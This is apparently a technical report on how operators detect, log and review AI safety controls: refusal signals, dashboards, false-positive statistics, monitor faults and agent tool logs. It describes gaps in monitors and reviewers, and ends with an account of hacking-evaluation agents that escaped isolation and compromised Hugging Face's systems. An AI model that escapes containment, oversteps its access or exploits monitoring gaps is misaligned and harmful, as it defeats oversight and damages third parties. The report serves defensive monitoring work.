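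Late labels arrive in separate messages with no text of their own. They identify a passage by character position, counted from the start of the prompt, so a program that counts from the start of the answer will hide the wrong passage. The first label isn't final, so an application that marks a passage as cleared after receiving it may do so too early. In a sample in which someone asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", one message labels characters 65 to 1,056 safe for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The next message covers the same characters and shows that the filter has found protected text and stopped the answer.

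Even detailed labels may not show which part of a longer process caused a block. On Microsoft's support forum, Microsoft Q&A, a user asked why the filter had stopped some runs of a research model although the uploaded files looked harmless. The reply said the filter could have acted on the prompt, the model's internal reasoning or the search results it fetched, and offered the reasoning as an informed guess. In another thread, a user who had switched the filters off still received a short apology with the status "incomplete". Jha (2025), a moderator there, suspected that the model itself had refused. An unusual status next to an apology therefore does not prove that a filter acted.

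### Bedrock, Gemini and NeMo Guardrails

Amazon's guardrails on its Bedrock platform are filters that the operator sets up and Amazon runs. By default, they check a streamed answer in chunks before the user sees it, which adds some delay, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. In the 2025 version of the interface, a block produced the stop reason `guardrail_intervened` and replaced the answer with a message the operator had written in advance. A program that ignored the stop reason would store that message as if the model had written it.

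The operator could also ask for a trace, a report with an assessment from each filter that acted. For harmful content, the trace gave the category, the classifier's confidence and the filter strength the operator had set. For a banned topic it gave the topic's name, and for a banned word the word itself. For a check on whether an answer agreed with its source documents, it gave a numerical score and the threshold. The trace therefore ranged from level 3 to level 5, depending on the filter. It covered only the operator's own guardrail, so if a model's maker ran another classifier behind it, the operator had to look for that classifier's signal elsewhere in the response.

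In 2025, Google's Gemini API gave a block reason for a rejected prompt and a finish reason for an interrupted answer. The response to a rejected prompt contained no candidate answers, so code that took the first answer without checking would crash, and the engineers might look for a bug in their own program. Safety ratings gave the probability of harm in each category, from negligible to high, and marked any category that had caused the block.

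Google and Microsoft both use the label "low", but Google's scale rates how likely the text is to be harmful, while Microsoft's rates how severe the harm is. A joking threat of murder could therefore be high on Microsoft's scale and low on Google's. An operator that uses both services should record the two kinds of label separately. Google's more general reasons, such as `OTHER`, gave the operator little information beyond the fact of the block.

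NVIDIA publishes NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit of rules, called "rails", that operators can run on their own servers. When a rail stopped a request, the 2025 version returned an apology as ordinary text, and by default nothing in the response marked it as a block. Operators could turn on a log that listed each rail that ran, its decisions, actions and running time, and whether it ended the exchange.

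The operator owns the rules in NeMo Guardrails, so it can see everything the toolkit records. When a rail uses a language model to judge whether a message breaks a policy, though, the log can include the question and the answer "yes", but not which phrase led to that answer. The toolkit also can't inspect a model that runs elsewhere. If the software company used it with a hosted model, the company would still need the fields in the provider's response to learn about the provider's controls.

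### How the services compare

The table places each service on the five levels of visibility, from level 1 (the operator knows only that a control exists) to level 5 (the operator can see the exact rule and the matching text). The entries for Bedrock, Gemini and NeMo Guardrails describe their 2025 versions.

| Service | Signal for a blocked request | Further detail | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Status 200, stop reason `refusal` | None | 2 |
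| Anthropic, since June 2026 | Status 200, stop reason `refusal` | Category and explanation | 3, or 2 if the category is null |
| OpenAI, most customers | Error `cyber_policy` after a loss of access | Policy area | 3 for the restriction, but not for the requests behind it |
| OpenAI, zero data retention | Error `cyber_policy`, sometimes in mid-stream | Policy area | 3, though the error may concern the request or the access |
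| Microsoft Azure | Status 400 for a prompt, finish reason `content_filter` for an answer | Severity in each category | 4, close to 5 for copied code |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Stop reason `guardrail_intervened` | Trace, if requested | 2 without the trace, 3 to 5 with it |
| Google Gemini | Block reason or finish reason | Probability in each category | 4 for rated categories, 2 for general reasons |
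| NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails | Ordinary text | Log of activated rails, if requested | 5 for the rule with the log, no signal without it |

The higher levels mostly belong to controls that the operator can adjust, because an operator needs to see scores to choose a threshold sensibly. For controls against cyberattacks and biological harm, which operators cannot adjust, Anthropic and OpenAI go no further than the policy area. The comparison is therefore not quite like for like, since filters for insults and filters for malware guard against people with very different motives. A higher level also doesn't make a service better in every respect. The five levels don't measure how fully a response shows which model answered, and Anthropic's record of attempts is the most thorough account of that here.

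### Classifying a response in code

The pseudocode below sorts a completed response from Anthropic, OpenAI's cybersecurity models or Azure. It leaves out OpenAI's other error codes. For a streamed response, it should run only after the last event arrives.

```
classify(response):

    # 1. An error, whether at the start or in mid-stream
    if response.error exists:
        if response.error.code is "content_filter" or "cyber_policy":
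            return BLOCKED, response.error.code
        return FAULT            # outage, rate limit, invalid request

    # 2. A success in which a control withheld the answer
    if response.stop_reason is "refusal":                  # Anthropic
        return BLOCKED, response.stop_details.category or "unnamed"
    if any answer has finish_reason "content_filter":      # Azure
        return BLOCKED, the categories marked as filtered

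    # 3. An answer from a substitute model                 # Anthropic
    for attempt in response.usage.iterations, if present:
        if attempt.type is "fallback_message":
            if response.content has a "fallback" block:
                return FALLBACK, attempt.model, its trigger category
            return FALLBACK, attempt.model, "see earlier turn"

    # 4. An answer that no filter checked                  # Azure
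    if any answer's filter results contain an error:
        return UNCHECKED

    return ANSWERED
```

The order of these checks matters. Step 1 tests for an error object because an OpenAI error can arrive after the status has already indicated success. The test for a refusal must come before the test for a fallback because a chain of models that all declined also leaves a `fallback_message` entry. Step 3 checks the record of attempts before the handoff marker, so it also detects later turns that went straight to the substitute model.

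With `cyber_policy`, `BLOCKED` may mean that the user or the organisation has lost access. An application that requests several answers from Azure should run the second test on each one separately, so that it can still show the ones that passed.

The software company can respond to each result differently. For `FAULT`, it can retry the same request after a pause. For `BLOCKED`, it should tell the customer that the assistant could not answer and offer another route, such as a human colleague. For `FALLBACK`, it can show the answer and record the model's name. For `UNCHECKED`, it might hold the answer back until its own filter has checked it.

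`ANSWERED` also includes answers in which the model declined in ordinary words, answers delayed by a safety check, and answers the provider altered without adding a field. The company can find the refusals by reading the text and may suspect a safety check from its timings, but nothing in the response distinguishes an altered answer from a normal one.

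## What do logs and dashboards show, and what do they miss?

An operator that sorts every response this way still learns about only one request at a time. It has to store and count the results to notice that refusals have doubled since Tuesday, or that one customer accounts for half of them, and the stored results still won't include information that the responses left out.

### The event record

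Every count starts from stored event records, which identify the control, the request, the time and the result. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Uber runs on its customer-facing agents. A language model compares each message and each answer with lists of what the agent should and should not do, then allows or blocks it. For every interaction, including those the filter allows, Uber stores the decision, the agent, the boundary checked, the policy version, the time the check took and the final outcome.

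Microsoft publishes a similar record format, which requires the decision and the type of content or action the control checked. The optional fields include a reason, the control's name and version, the policy's identifier and whether the control changed the text.

The table combines these fields with the ones an operator needs to report a mistake, using the example of the customer whose question about a failed update got no answer.

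| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Time and request ID | 14:02:11 UTC, the provider's ID | Find the same request in the provider's records |
| Customer | A scrambled identifier | Notice repeated blocks |
| Product and route | Support assistant, streamed | Find faults that affect only one route |
| Stage | Input | Separate blocked questions from blocked answers |
| Control and owner | The provider's classifier | Know whom to ask |
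| Policy version | Unknown | Tell a rule change from a change in customers' behaviour |
| Finding | "cyber", no score | Group similar cases |
| Decision | Refuse | Count what the control decided |
| Final outcome | The customer saw an apology | Check that the decision took effect |
| Models requested and used | The same model, no answer | Detect a fallback |

A filter's decision can differ from the final outcome. The filter may decide to block a text that the application then shows anyway, and an operator that stores only the decision will believe the text was blocked.

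The policy version helps engineers explain a change in the number of blocked messages. Suppose the software company's own filter blocks 20 messages a day until Monday and 60 on Tuesday. If the company activated version 13 of its rules on Tuesday morning, the new rules are the likely cause. If version 12 was active on both days, the engineers should look at the customers' messages or at recent changes to the assistant. Engineers also need to be able to look up the exact rules behind a version number. When Uber applies a policy, its system copies the lists into a snapshot that later edits do not affect.

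For a provider's classifier, the operator usually has to leave the policy version field empty. Anthropic's refusal details, for example, contain a category and an explanation but no policy version. The operator can compare dates with the provider's published changes, but an unannounced threshold change looks the same as a change in what customers ask.

### Counts and alerts

Counting refusals by customer as well as by category shows whether they are spread across many customers or concentrated in a few. If 50 cybersecurity refusals come from 50 customers, the assistant probably has a fault, such as passing on raw error logs. If 40 of the 50 come from one customer, someone should read that customer's messages.

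Alerts are difficult to set when blocks are rare. With the 50 wrong refusals a month from the earlier example, the software company would see fewer than two a day. If it set an alert for five in a day, chance alone would trigger the alert about once every five weeks, assuming the refusals occur independently. An alert for a day with no refusals would go off more often, about one day in five. A week without any would be unlikely enough to justify checking that the classifier still works.

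Some alerts need more information about who sent a request. In an example from Microsoft, a support bot's log includes the end user's identifier and internet address, the application and the model deployment. Microsoft's security software can then raise an alert for patterns such as suspected prompt injection, which is text meant to override the assistant's instructions.

### Three dashboards

Microsoft provides a dashboard called Risks & Safety monitoring for model deployments that use its content filter. As of July 2025, it showed the number and share of blocked requests, how these changed over time, and the severity levels the filter assigned. The severity charts also included text the filter flagged but did not block. The category charts covered only hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence, so they were little help in telling whether error logs were triggering a prompt-attack detector.

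A separate pane listed potentially abusive users, each with an abuse score from 0 to 1, the recent change in that score and the share of abusive requests in each category. The operator had to send a user identifier with each request and set up its own database for the results. Microsoft advised operators to check the list against other information before slowing down or suspending anyone. This is sensible because the score comes from a model's analysis of the user's requests and behaviour. A customer who keeps pasting the same harmless log could look like a persistent abuser.

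Amazon's dashboard gives more detail about the control but less about end users. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock Guardrails using CloudWatch metrics* lists metrics for the number of checks, their delay, errors, and interventions (times a guardrail acted). Operators can break interventions down by input or output, by five policy types, such as banned topics and sensitive information, or by guardrail version, which makes it easy to see a jump that begins with a new version. But the metrics treat "content policy" as a single type, so an operator needs the trace in the individual response to learn whether the problem was insults or violence. The metrics can't be broken down by end user.

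Google's Model Armor, a service that screens prompts and answers, has a summary page that shows the total number of interactions and the numbers flagged and blocked, according to Google Cloud. If the operator turns on logging of checks, each log entry also includes the prompt, the response and the filter's findings, according to Google Cloud's *Configure logging*. A separate setting logs changes to the template, which is the set of filters and thresholds in use. Operators should probably turn both on, because Google Cloud's *View Model Armor trace spans* lists the template's name among the attributes for each check, but no version. The operator can use the log of template changes to work out which settings applied at the time.

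Even with logging on, finding out who triggered a filter can take some work. Google Cloud's *Correlate Model Armor logs with Gemini Enterprise logs* describes three log entries that are created when an employee sends a prompt to Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for companies. One has the detailed findings but no user identity, another has the identity and a session token, and the third has only the overall verdict and a trace identifier. To connect a finding to a person, the operator extracts the token from a label in the findings entry, corrects for small differences in encoding, and searches for the same token in the entry with the identity. Writing the matching code in advance saves time during an incident.

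Requests that a filter never judged can be missing from all these totals. When Amazon receives too many requests, it turns some away and counts these throttled requests in a separate metric, not as checks or errors. If Model Armor receives a type of content it does not support, it records an error in the request's trace. Uber's filter rejects overlong messages before its model reads them, and these make up 2.1% of production traffic. Operators can't infer anyone's intentions from these rejections. Uber monitors them separately, and other operators should do the same.

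A 2024 version of Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI monitoring data reference* lists a metric for the total volume sent for a safety check. If that volume falls while the assistant's traffic stays level, some requests may be bypassing the filter.

### How far OpenTelemetry has got

An operator that uses several services has to reconcile records that use different names for the same fact. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring data, could remove much of this work by standardising the names. It organises data into traces, which follow one request through a system, and spans, which record the individual steps. If every control produced a span, the software company could open one trace and see that the provider's classifier had allowed a question and the company's own filter had then blocked the answer.

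OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* lists the shared names as "Development". Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, writes that the project moved them in June 2026 to their own repository, which had no official release as of 21 August. Operators therefore do not yet have a stable common format for control decisions.

Companies have started logging safety controls without a shared standard, but their formats overlap. Google's spans and Microsoft's monitoring library both use the name `apply_guardrail` and have fields for the decision, the reason and the policy. Microsoft recommends giving each control that runs its own span, placed under the operation it protects. Google warns that its attribute names may change. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails uses OpenTelemetry's names for token counts and model settings, but its two engines do not set the same attributes.

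Even if a finished standard defined a field for the policy version, it could not force providers to fill it in. For a hosted model, the operator's software would have to create the span from whatever the response contains.

### Why a block rate is not an error rate

Most dashboards show the block rate, the share of requests that a control stopped, at the top. Without more information, operators can't conclude from a low block rate that few customers are having trouble, or from a high one that there are many attacks.

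Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a month, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are harmful. Its classifier catches 950 (95%) of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 4,995 (0.5%) of the 999,000 legitimate ones, so only 16% of its 5,945 flags are correct. Although the classifier is quite accurate on each type of request, most of its flags are wrong because legitimate requests outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1.

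The table compares this service with another invented one, which has more harmful traffic and a classifier that makes fewer false flags.

| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harmful requests | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Harmful requests flagged | 950 (95%) | 4,750 (95%) |
| Legitimate requests flagged | 4,995 (0.5%) | 1,194 (0.12%) |
| All flags | 5,945 | 5,944 |
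| Block rate | 0.59% | 0.59% |
| Share of flags that are right | 16% | 80% |

The two services would look the same on a dashboard, but Service A should stop blocking ordinary customers, while Service B has an abuse problem. A rise in the block rate is just as ambiguous, because more attacks, a stricter classifier or a new product feature can cause it.

Test results can mislead in the same way. On a benchmark in which about half the messages deserved a block, the best version of the filter that Pal and colleagues tested caught 95.3% of those messages and wrongly blocked 3.6% of the legitimate ones, so about 96% of its blocks were right. At the same rates on Service A's traffic, fewer than 3% of its blocks would be right. Uber's real figure is probably much better, since its filter can also block harmless questions outside an agent's job, which are likely far more common than attacks. Uber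 also reports a false-block rate below 1% in production, but that doesn't show that most of its blocks are right, because most of Service A's flags are wrong even with a false-block rate of 0.5%.

### Which requests to review

To discover the 16%, Service A needs people to read a random sample of the flagged requests. Three hundred would be enough for a useful estimate. About 48 would be harmful, and the company could conclude that the true share was probably between 12% and 20%. If the reviewers instead read only the requests that customers complained about, nearly all of those requests would be false positives, because attackers rarely complain to support.

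The flagged sample cannot show what the classifier missed. Service A's classifier missed 50 harmful requests among the 994,055 it did not flag, or about one in 20,000. A reviewer who reads 1,000 of these unflagged requests at random has roughly a 5% chance of finding even one miss. Finding none would still be compatible with almost 3,000 missed requests. In that case, the classifier would be catching only about a quarter of the harmful traffic without the company knowing.

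Reading interactions at random is therefore too slow for finding misses, so Uber uses a stronger model to narrow the search. This judge model receives the interaction and a description of the agent's job, but not the filter's decision, so it cannot copy that decision. People then review the cases where the judge and the filter disagree, and a sample of those where they agree.

Suppose Service A runs such a judge on 100,000 unflagged requests, and the judge is as accurate as the classifier. About five of these requests are harmful, and the judge would flag most of them along with about 500 harmless ones, so reviewers would read about 500 texts instead of 100,000. But the judge may miss the same harmful requests as the classifier, so it is also worth reading some of the cases where they agree. When they disagree, either could be wrong, so Uber does not count a disagreement as an error until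 a person has decided.

The review can also improve the control. In one round, Pal and colleagues studied the filter's mistakes on their benchmark and reworded its list of permitted tasks. The filter then caught 93.5% of requests outside an agent's job, up from 83.3%, and its rate of false blocks barely changed. For production changes, Uber keeps the examples that prompted a change separate from those used to test it, and puts near-duplicates and messages from the same attack campaign in the same group. Otherwise a new rule could pass the test only because it fits messages its author had already read.

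An operator can do only part of this for a provider's classifier. It can review its own refused requests if it kept the text, and it is well placed to tell whether a customer's question was legitimate. It can also run a judge on the requests that went through. But it usually doesn't know the provider's exact rules, so its reviewers may apply a different standard for what counts as harmful.

### Running a trial policy in parallel

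Uber tests new policies in what it calls shadow mode. The new policy evaluates a sample of production requests while the active policy continues to make the decisions, so the test doesn't affect what customers see. The company then studies the cases where the two policies differ.

Suppose Service A tries out a policy that would drop 3,500 of its 5,945 flags and add no new ones. The lower block rate alone doesn't show whether this is an improvement. The company reads a random sample of 200 of the 3,500 flagged requests and finds that four are harmful. If the same 2% rate holds for all 3,500, the new policy would let through about 70 more harmful requests and 3,430 more legitimate ones each month. The share of correct flags would rise from 16% to 36%. The change is probably worth it if the harm is insults in a support chat, but it may not be if the harm is instructions that could help someone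 build a weapon.

At Uber, a policy that passes this stage first takes effect in a limited rollout. If something goes wrong, the company can stop the rollout and keep or restore the old snapshot. A person has to approve each activation.

Smaller operators can get something similar from settings that record a verdict without acting on it, such as Microsoft's annotate-only mode. The gateway software agentgateway, which can apply Model Armor to traffic between an application and a model, has an audit mode that logs the verdict and forwards the content unchanged. Testing a control in this way is safe only if another control is still active, because harmful content otherwise gets through.

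A parallel run can't test a new output filter on questions that the active policy blocks, because the model never answers them. The run will therefore show little about how the filter would perform if the company relaxed the input filter at the same time. Operators also can't test a provider's next classifier this way unless the provider offers a trial.

### When a detection leads nowhere

A control can also detect a violation correctly and still have no effect. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (Liao, 2026) reproduced such a fault in NeMo Guardrails. A detector found a forbidden pattern of characters in the model's output and returned a positive result, but the software didn't connect that result to the decision to block, so the text went through. After a repair added the connection, the same text was blocked.

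Liao looked for similar faults in public fixes to open-source software for language models and agents. For each candidate, he compared the versions just before and after the fix, using a test he calls a canary contract. The canary is a harmless marker, such as a made-up password or the name of a forbidden tool, placed only in the part of the data that the fix affected. The test checks whether the marker reaches the monitor and, if the monitor is supposed to trigger an action, whether it does. A case counts only if the older version fails the test while otherwise running normally, and the fixed version passes.

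He confirmed 18 cases in 11 groups of projects, written in four programming environments. They fall into four types.

| Type | Cases | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier | 5 | The evidence is in a place the monitor does not read, or lacks a label it needs |
| Adapter | 5 | The monitor finds a match, but the result does not reach the action |
| Authority | 4 | Two fields describe the same event differently, and the monitor uses the wrong one |
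| Surface | 4 | The software accepts a new type of input, such as images or live streams, that the monitor does not check |

In 14 of the 18 cases, the fault affected enforcement. In five of these, the software let through content that the repaired version blocked, filtered or rewrote. In three, it continued past a point where it should have stopped or taken a different route, and in six, a configured rule, limit or hook did not take effect. In the other four cases, the fault kept evidence from a checking tool, a safety prompt or a log.

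Liao also examined which tests would have caught the problems in five cases. Ordinary tests of whether the application worked passed in all five. Testing whether the monitor could detect the marker would still have missed the NeMo fault, because the detector had detected the pattern.

These numbers do not measure how common such faults are, because Liao chose only faults that had already been found and repaired and that he could reproduce reliably. A random batch of 55 accepted code changes produced no confirmed case. In a later check of 300 recent code proposals, 27 matched his search terms, and he confirmed one new case, with three still under examination. Liao compared only the faulty version with its repair, so none of the 18 cases shows that a control had worked before an update broke it. Eight of them involved new types of input that an existing policy did not yet cover. The study is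 strong evidence that these faults occur in widely different software, but it tells any one operator little about how much to worry.

On a dashboard, such a fault can look like an improvement because the block rate falls. If Service A's classifier lost its link to the blocking step, it would still detect 5,945 requests a month, but none would be blocked. An operator that records findings and final outcomes separately would see the gap at once. If the evidence never reaches the monitor, detections and blocks both fall, and the operator can't tell the fault from a quiet month using the records alone.

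An operator can catch both types by regularly sending a harmless test text that should trigger the control. For Anthropic's classifiers, this can be the string Anthropic publishes for testing refusals. The operator should send the test by every route that customers use, because a control may work on one and fail on another. On Microsoft's forum, Jha discussed a filter that worked correctly in direct tests but apparently not when requests came through an agent. He suspected a fault in the platform and suggested running the same deployment both ways to confirm it. Test requests need a label in the log so that nobody counts them as attacks.

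### The privacy cost of stored text

Reviewers have to read a request to judge it, so all this checking depends on storing some text. Flagged text is often more sensitive than the rest. It may include a customer's thoughts about self-harm, a description of abuse, or an error log with a password in it. At Service A, 84% of the stored messages, almost 5,000 a month, would come from legitimate requests, but their presence in the log would suggest that their senders did something wrong.

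The defaults and examples of large services do not always keep this collection small. If an operator turns on logging for Model Armor's checks, the logs include prompts and responses, even those no reviewer will need. Microsoft's sample log for a support bot links each request to an end user and an internet address. For its list of abusive users, Microsoft asks operators to send random identifiers without personal details and to keep the results in a database whose access they control. The random identifiers limit what Microsoft's dashboard reveals, but the operator can usually still match them to names.

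Uber's routine metrics contain identifiers and totals but no prompts or answers. For debugging and improvement, Uber keeps only a sample of the text, shortened or stripped of private details. It restricts who can read the sample and deletes it after a set period. Service A could do much the same, since 300 flagged messages are enough to estimate how often the classifier is right.

Another option is to store a hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from the text. Microsoft's record format has a field for one. Identical messages produce the same hash, so an operator that doesn't keep the messages can still notice that a customer has sent the same log six times. But changing a single timestamp in the log produces a completely different hash, and no reviewer can tell from a hash whether a message was harmful. Someone who can guess a short message can also compute its hash and check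 whether it appears in the records.

Less storage and less human review can make controls less accurate. Microsoft lets eligible customers apply to change how it monitors their use for abuse, but warns that detection may be less accurate without human review. Operators face the same trade-off with their own logs. An operator that keeps only a sample of message text will often lack the message a customer complains about. It can still keep the event record for every request and ask the customer to resend the message. Most people who want help with a failed update, for example, will still have the error log.

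## What changes when the AI system acts through tools?

When the software company's assistant only writes text, the stored conversation shows nearly everything it did for a customer. An agent also runs commands, reads files and calls other services, and its final message may mention only some of these actions. The operator therefore needs event records that show which actions the agent proposed, which ones a control allowed, and what happened when the allowed actions ran.

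Ordinary security logs record that a program started, a file changed or a process tried to connect to a website. OpenAI (2026), describing how it runs its coding agent Codex internally, notes that security staff must still work out why the agent acted and what the user wanted. If a folder disappears from the company's source code, the system log can trace the deletion to the agent's process, but only the agent's own records can show whether a developer asked for it or the agent misread a request to tidy up.

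### Controls that the operator sets

The provider's classifiers still check the model's inputs and outputs, but the operator sets most of the controls on what an agent can access or change. Suppose the software company gives its developers a coding agent that runs on their laptops and uses a hosted model. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers of control for Codex when it runs this way. A sandbox limits what the agent's commands can technically do. By default, they can change files only in the current project and cannot use the network. An approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask for approval, for instance before it edits a file outside the project.

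The operator can add finer rules. If it turns on network access, it can list allowed and forbidden sites, and the forbidden list takes precedence. It can also let some commands run without approval and block others.

Constant requests for approval slow people down, so OpenAI built a second agent to answer many of the requests Codex makes. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

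An operator that stored only the seven denials would miss the actions the reviewer wrongly allowed. In tests with artificial cases of an agent overstepping its task, the reviewer caught 90.3% and let the rest through. It also does not check what happens inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer provides no guarantees and is not a defence against a model that hides its intentions.

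The number of denials also depends on how permissive the rules are. At OpenAI, a sizable minority of users had allowed every command that begins with "python", so those commands ran outside the sandbox without review. Few denials can mean that the agent was careful or that the rules were permissive, and the operator can't tell which without knowing the settings in force at the time. Codex records the sandbox and approval settings when a conversation starts.

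A reviewer can also become unavailable. For agents that do sensitive cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises operators to deny unauthorised actions, pause doubtful ones for a human, keep audit logs, and "fail closed", which means denying an action when no review is available. Codex's automatic review also fails closed, whereas Microsoft's content filter on Azure lets requests through when it is down. The drawback of failing closed is that work stops when the reviewer does. Codex gives timeouts their own status, and operators should count them separately from denials. Twenty timeouts in an hour suggest that the reviewer is overloaded, and the agent may have done nothing unusual.

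### One task, step by step

A developer at the software company asks the coding agent to update a library that handles dates. The agent reads the library's web page, which recommends a command that downloads an installation script from another site and runs it. The agent proposes that command, and the company's settings deny it. The agent then installs the same version from the company's own package store, which the settings allow, and runs the tests. Its final answer reads: "I updated the library to version 4.2, and all the tests pass."

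The table shows the records this hypothetical task might produce, except for the requests to the model between steps. The event names come from *Monitoring*, Anthropic's guide to the logs of its coding agent, Claude Code.

| Step | Event | Main fields | What the operator learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The developer makes the request | `user_prompt` | Length, text redacted | A task began |
| 2. The agent asks to read the web page | `tool_decision` | Accept, source `config` | The settings allowed it |
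| 3. The page arrives | `tool_result` | Success | Outside text reached the model |
| 4. The agent proposes the page's command | `tool_decision` | Reject, source `config` | A control denied an action |
| 5. The agent proposes the package store | `tool_decision` | Accept, source `config` | The agent tried another route |
| 6. The installation ends | `tool_result` | Success | The second route worked |
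| 7. The agent runs the tests | `tool_decision`, then `tool_result` | Accept, then success | The tests ran |
| 8. The agent answers | `assistant_response` | Length, text redacted | The task ended |

All these events share the same `prompt.id`, so one search retrieves the whole sequence. Step 4 has no `tool_result` because Claude Code writes that event only for calls that ran. A dashboard built only on `tool_result` events would show three successful calls and no denial.

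The denial kept an unknown script off the laptop, but the company would conclude from the final answer that no control had acted. It might also assume that the agent had followed the web page's instructions, and recommend the page to other developers. If the company later drops the rule because it never seems to block anything, the next agent that reads the page may run the script.

The company can also misread the log if it takes success after a denial as proof that all was well. The agent may have found a safer route, as in this example, or it may have found another way to do what the rule was meant to prevent. To tell which happened, someone has to compare the commands in steps 4 and 5, but Claude Code leaves both out of its log by default. The operator can turn on a setting that includes them, but commands sometimes contain passwords.

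Even then, the log does not identify the rule that matched. The source `config` covers company policy and the developer's own settings, among other things. Claude Code also reports `config` when the approval request fails, for example when the program that should answer it returns an invalid result. The company can look up the rule it wrote, but with the event record alone, it is at level 2, where it knows that a control fired but not why.

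### When nobody typed the trigger

The model read the web page in step 3, and a provider's classifier may check such material too. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that the classifiers on Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 review everything the model reads, including its memory, files, search results and content from connected services. A user can therefore trigger a fallback without typing anything unusual.

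Suppose a developer asks the agent to summarise this week's support tickets, and one ticket contains the error log with the commit hashes. A classifier flags the log, and a weaker model writes the summary. An engineer who investigates will probably start with the developer's request and find nothing wrong with it. The company might then report a false positive to the provider but quote the wrong text, or it might suspect the developer of wrongdoing.

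Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message before retrying on the stronger model. When the trigger is in a ticket, the edit will probably help only if it keeps the agent from reading the ticket again.

Claude Code logs refusals as `api_refusal` events, which can narrow the search for the cause. If the request used a result from a connected server, the event names the server. But any server the company set up itself appears only as "custom", so a company with several of them also has to check the preceding tool events. The name also identifies only the source of what the model had just received, which may not be what triggered the classifier. To find the trigger, an engineer can repeat the task with one source removed at a time. A few careful attempts are better than many because some providers count flagged requests towards a restriction.

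According to Anthropic, the refusal event includes the policy category only if the operator has turned on detailed logging. Even then, it omits the category if another model has already taken over the request, although the API response now gives the reason for the handoff. Claude Code can also log the raw responses, but that setting also stores the entire conversation. If the substitute model refuses too, one question can produce two refusal events, so an operator that adds up events will overstate the number of customers or developers who got no answer.

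### What companies record in practice

Codex and Claude Code can both send their event records to the operator's own monitoring system through OpenTelemetry. By default, both leave this export off and redact the user's prompts. For each tool decision, Codex records whether the action went ahead and whether the configuration or the user decided. Claude Code distinguishes more cases, such as a one-time approval, a permanent approval, an explicit "no" and a prompt that the user dismissed without answering. The last two are worth separating because a user who dismisses a prompt may not have made a judgement about the action.

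Claude Code also records changes of permission mode, including switches to the mode that bypasses permissions. After such a switch, operators can infer little about the agent's behaviour from an absence of denials. Companies can lock the address to which developers' machines send their logs, but according to Anthropic, a developer can still turn off the export unless the company locks that setting too. A laptop that sends no records may be idle, or its export may have stopped.

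When a laptop's security software reports that Codex did something odd, OpenAI uses an AI agent to examine the Codex logs, including the original request, the tool calls, the approvals and any network blocks. The agent passes its analysis to the security team, which separates expected behaviour and harmless mistakes from cases that need action. OpenAI also uses the logs to adjust its network rules, based on how often they block or interrupt people.

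The sample configuration in that account turns on prompt logging, while OpenAI advises other operators to leave it off unless their policy explicitly permits it. The two can be consistent, since an AI company may have stronger reasons to inspect its own staff's agents. But an operator that leaves logging off will lack the original request, which is where OpenAI's own triage begins. OpenAI gives no figures for false alarms or response times, so its account is better evidence of which records are useful than of how well the process works.

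### The laboratory as operator

A laboratory that runs its own agents is both provider and operator, so it can record whatever it likes about the model and the controls. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes the limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. The company saw unwanted behaviour that its earlier tests had not captured, and paused access. Many of its controls judged one action at a time, so they could miss a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together led to a result nobody would have approved.

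Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added a monitor that follows the agent's whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume the work if it was a false alarm. The user knows best what the task was for, but also wants it finished. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect the agent's actions and the monitor's interventions. In a replay of a small set of earlier problem sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. OpenAI does not say how long people took to notice the original problems or how often the new monitor is wrong.

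On the day that post appeared, OpenAI also found evidence that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well several models could hack, with some safeguards deliberately switched off, in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. The agents escaped, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI's August technical report lists the signals that came before and after the incident.

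| Date | Signal | Who saw it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents exchanging messages through an internal service, and forbidden internet access | An internal team | No response stated |
| 27 June | Alert about a scan of the research network | On-call responders | They traced it to a hacking evaluation and advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Alert after the internal service failed | Incident responders | They found that agents had gained administrator access, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
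| 19 July | Alert about unusual account activity | Incident responders | They began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later |

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI discovered the link on 20 July, when its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI recognised its own role 55 days after a team first saw the behaviour, 23 days after the first automated alert and nine days after the intrusion began.

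OpenAI's monitoring did raise an alert in June, and the responders traced it to the right evaluation. The report gives no reason why they let the run continue. One plausible reason is that activity resembling an attack looks normal during a test of hacking skills. To tell a permitted attack from a forbidden one, responders need a record of which systems the agent was allowed to reach alongside the record of what it did.

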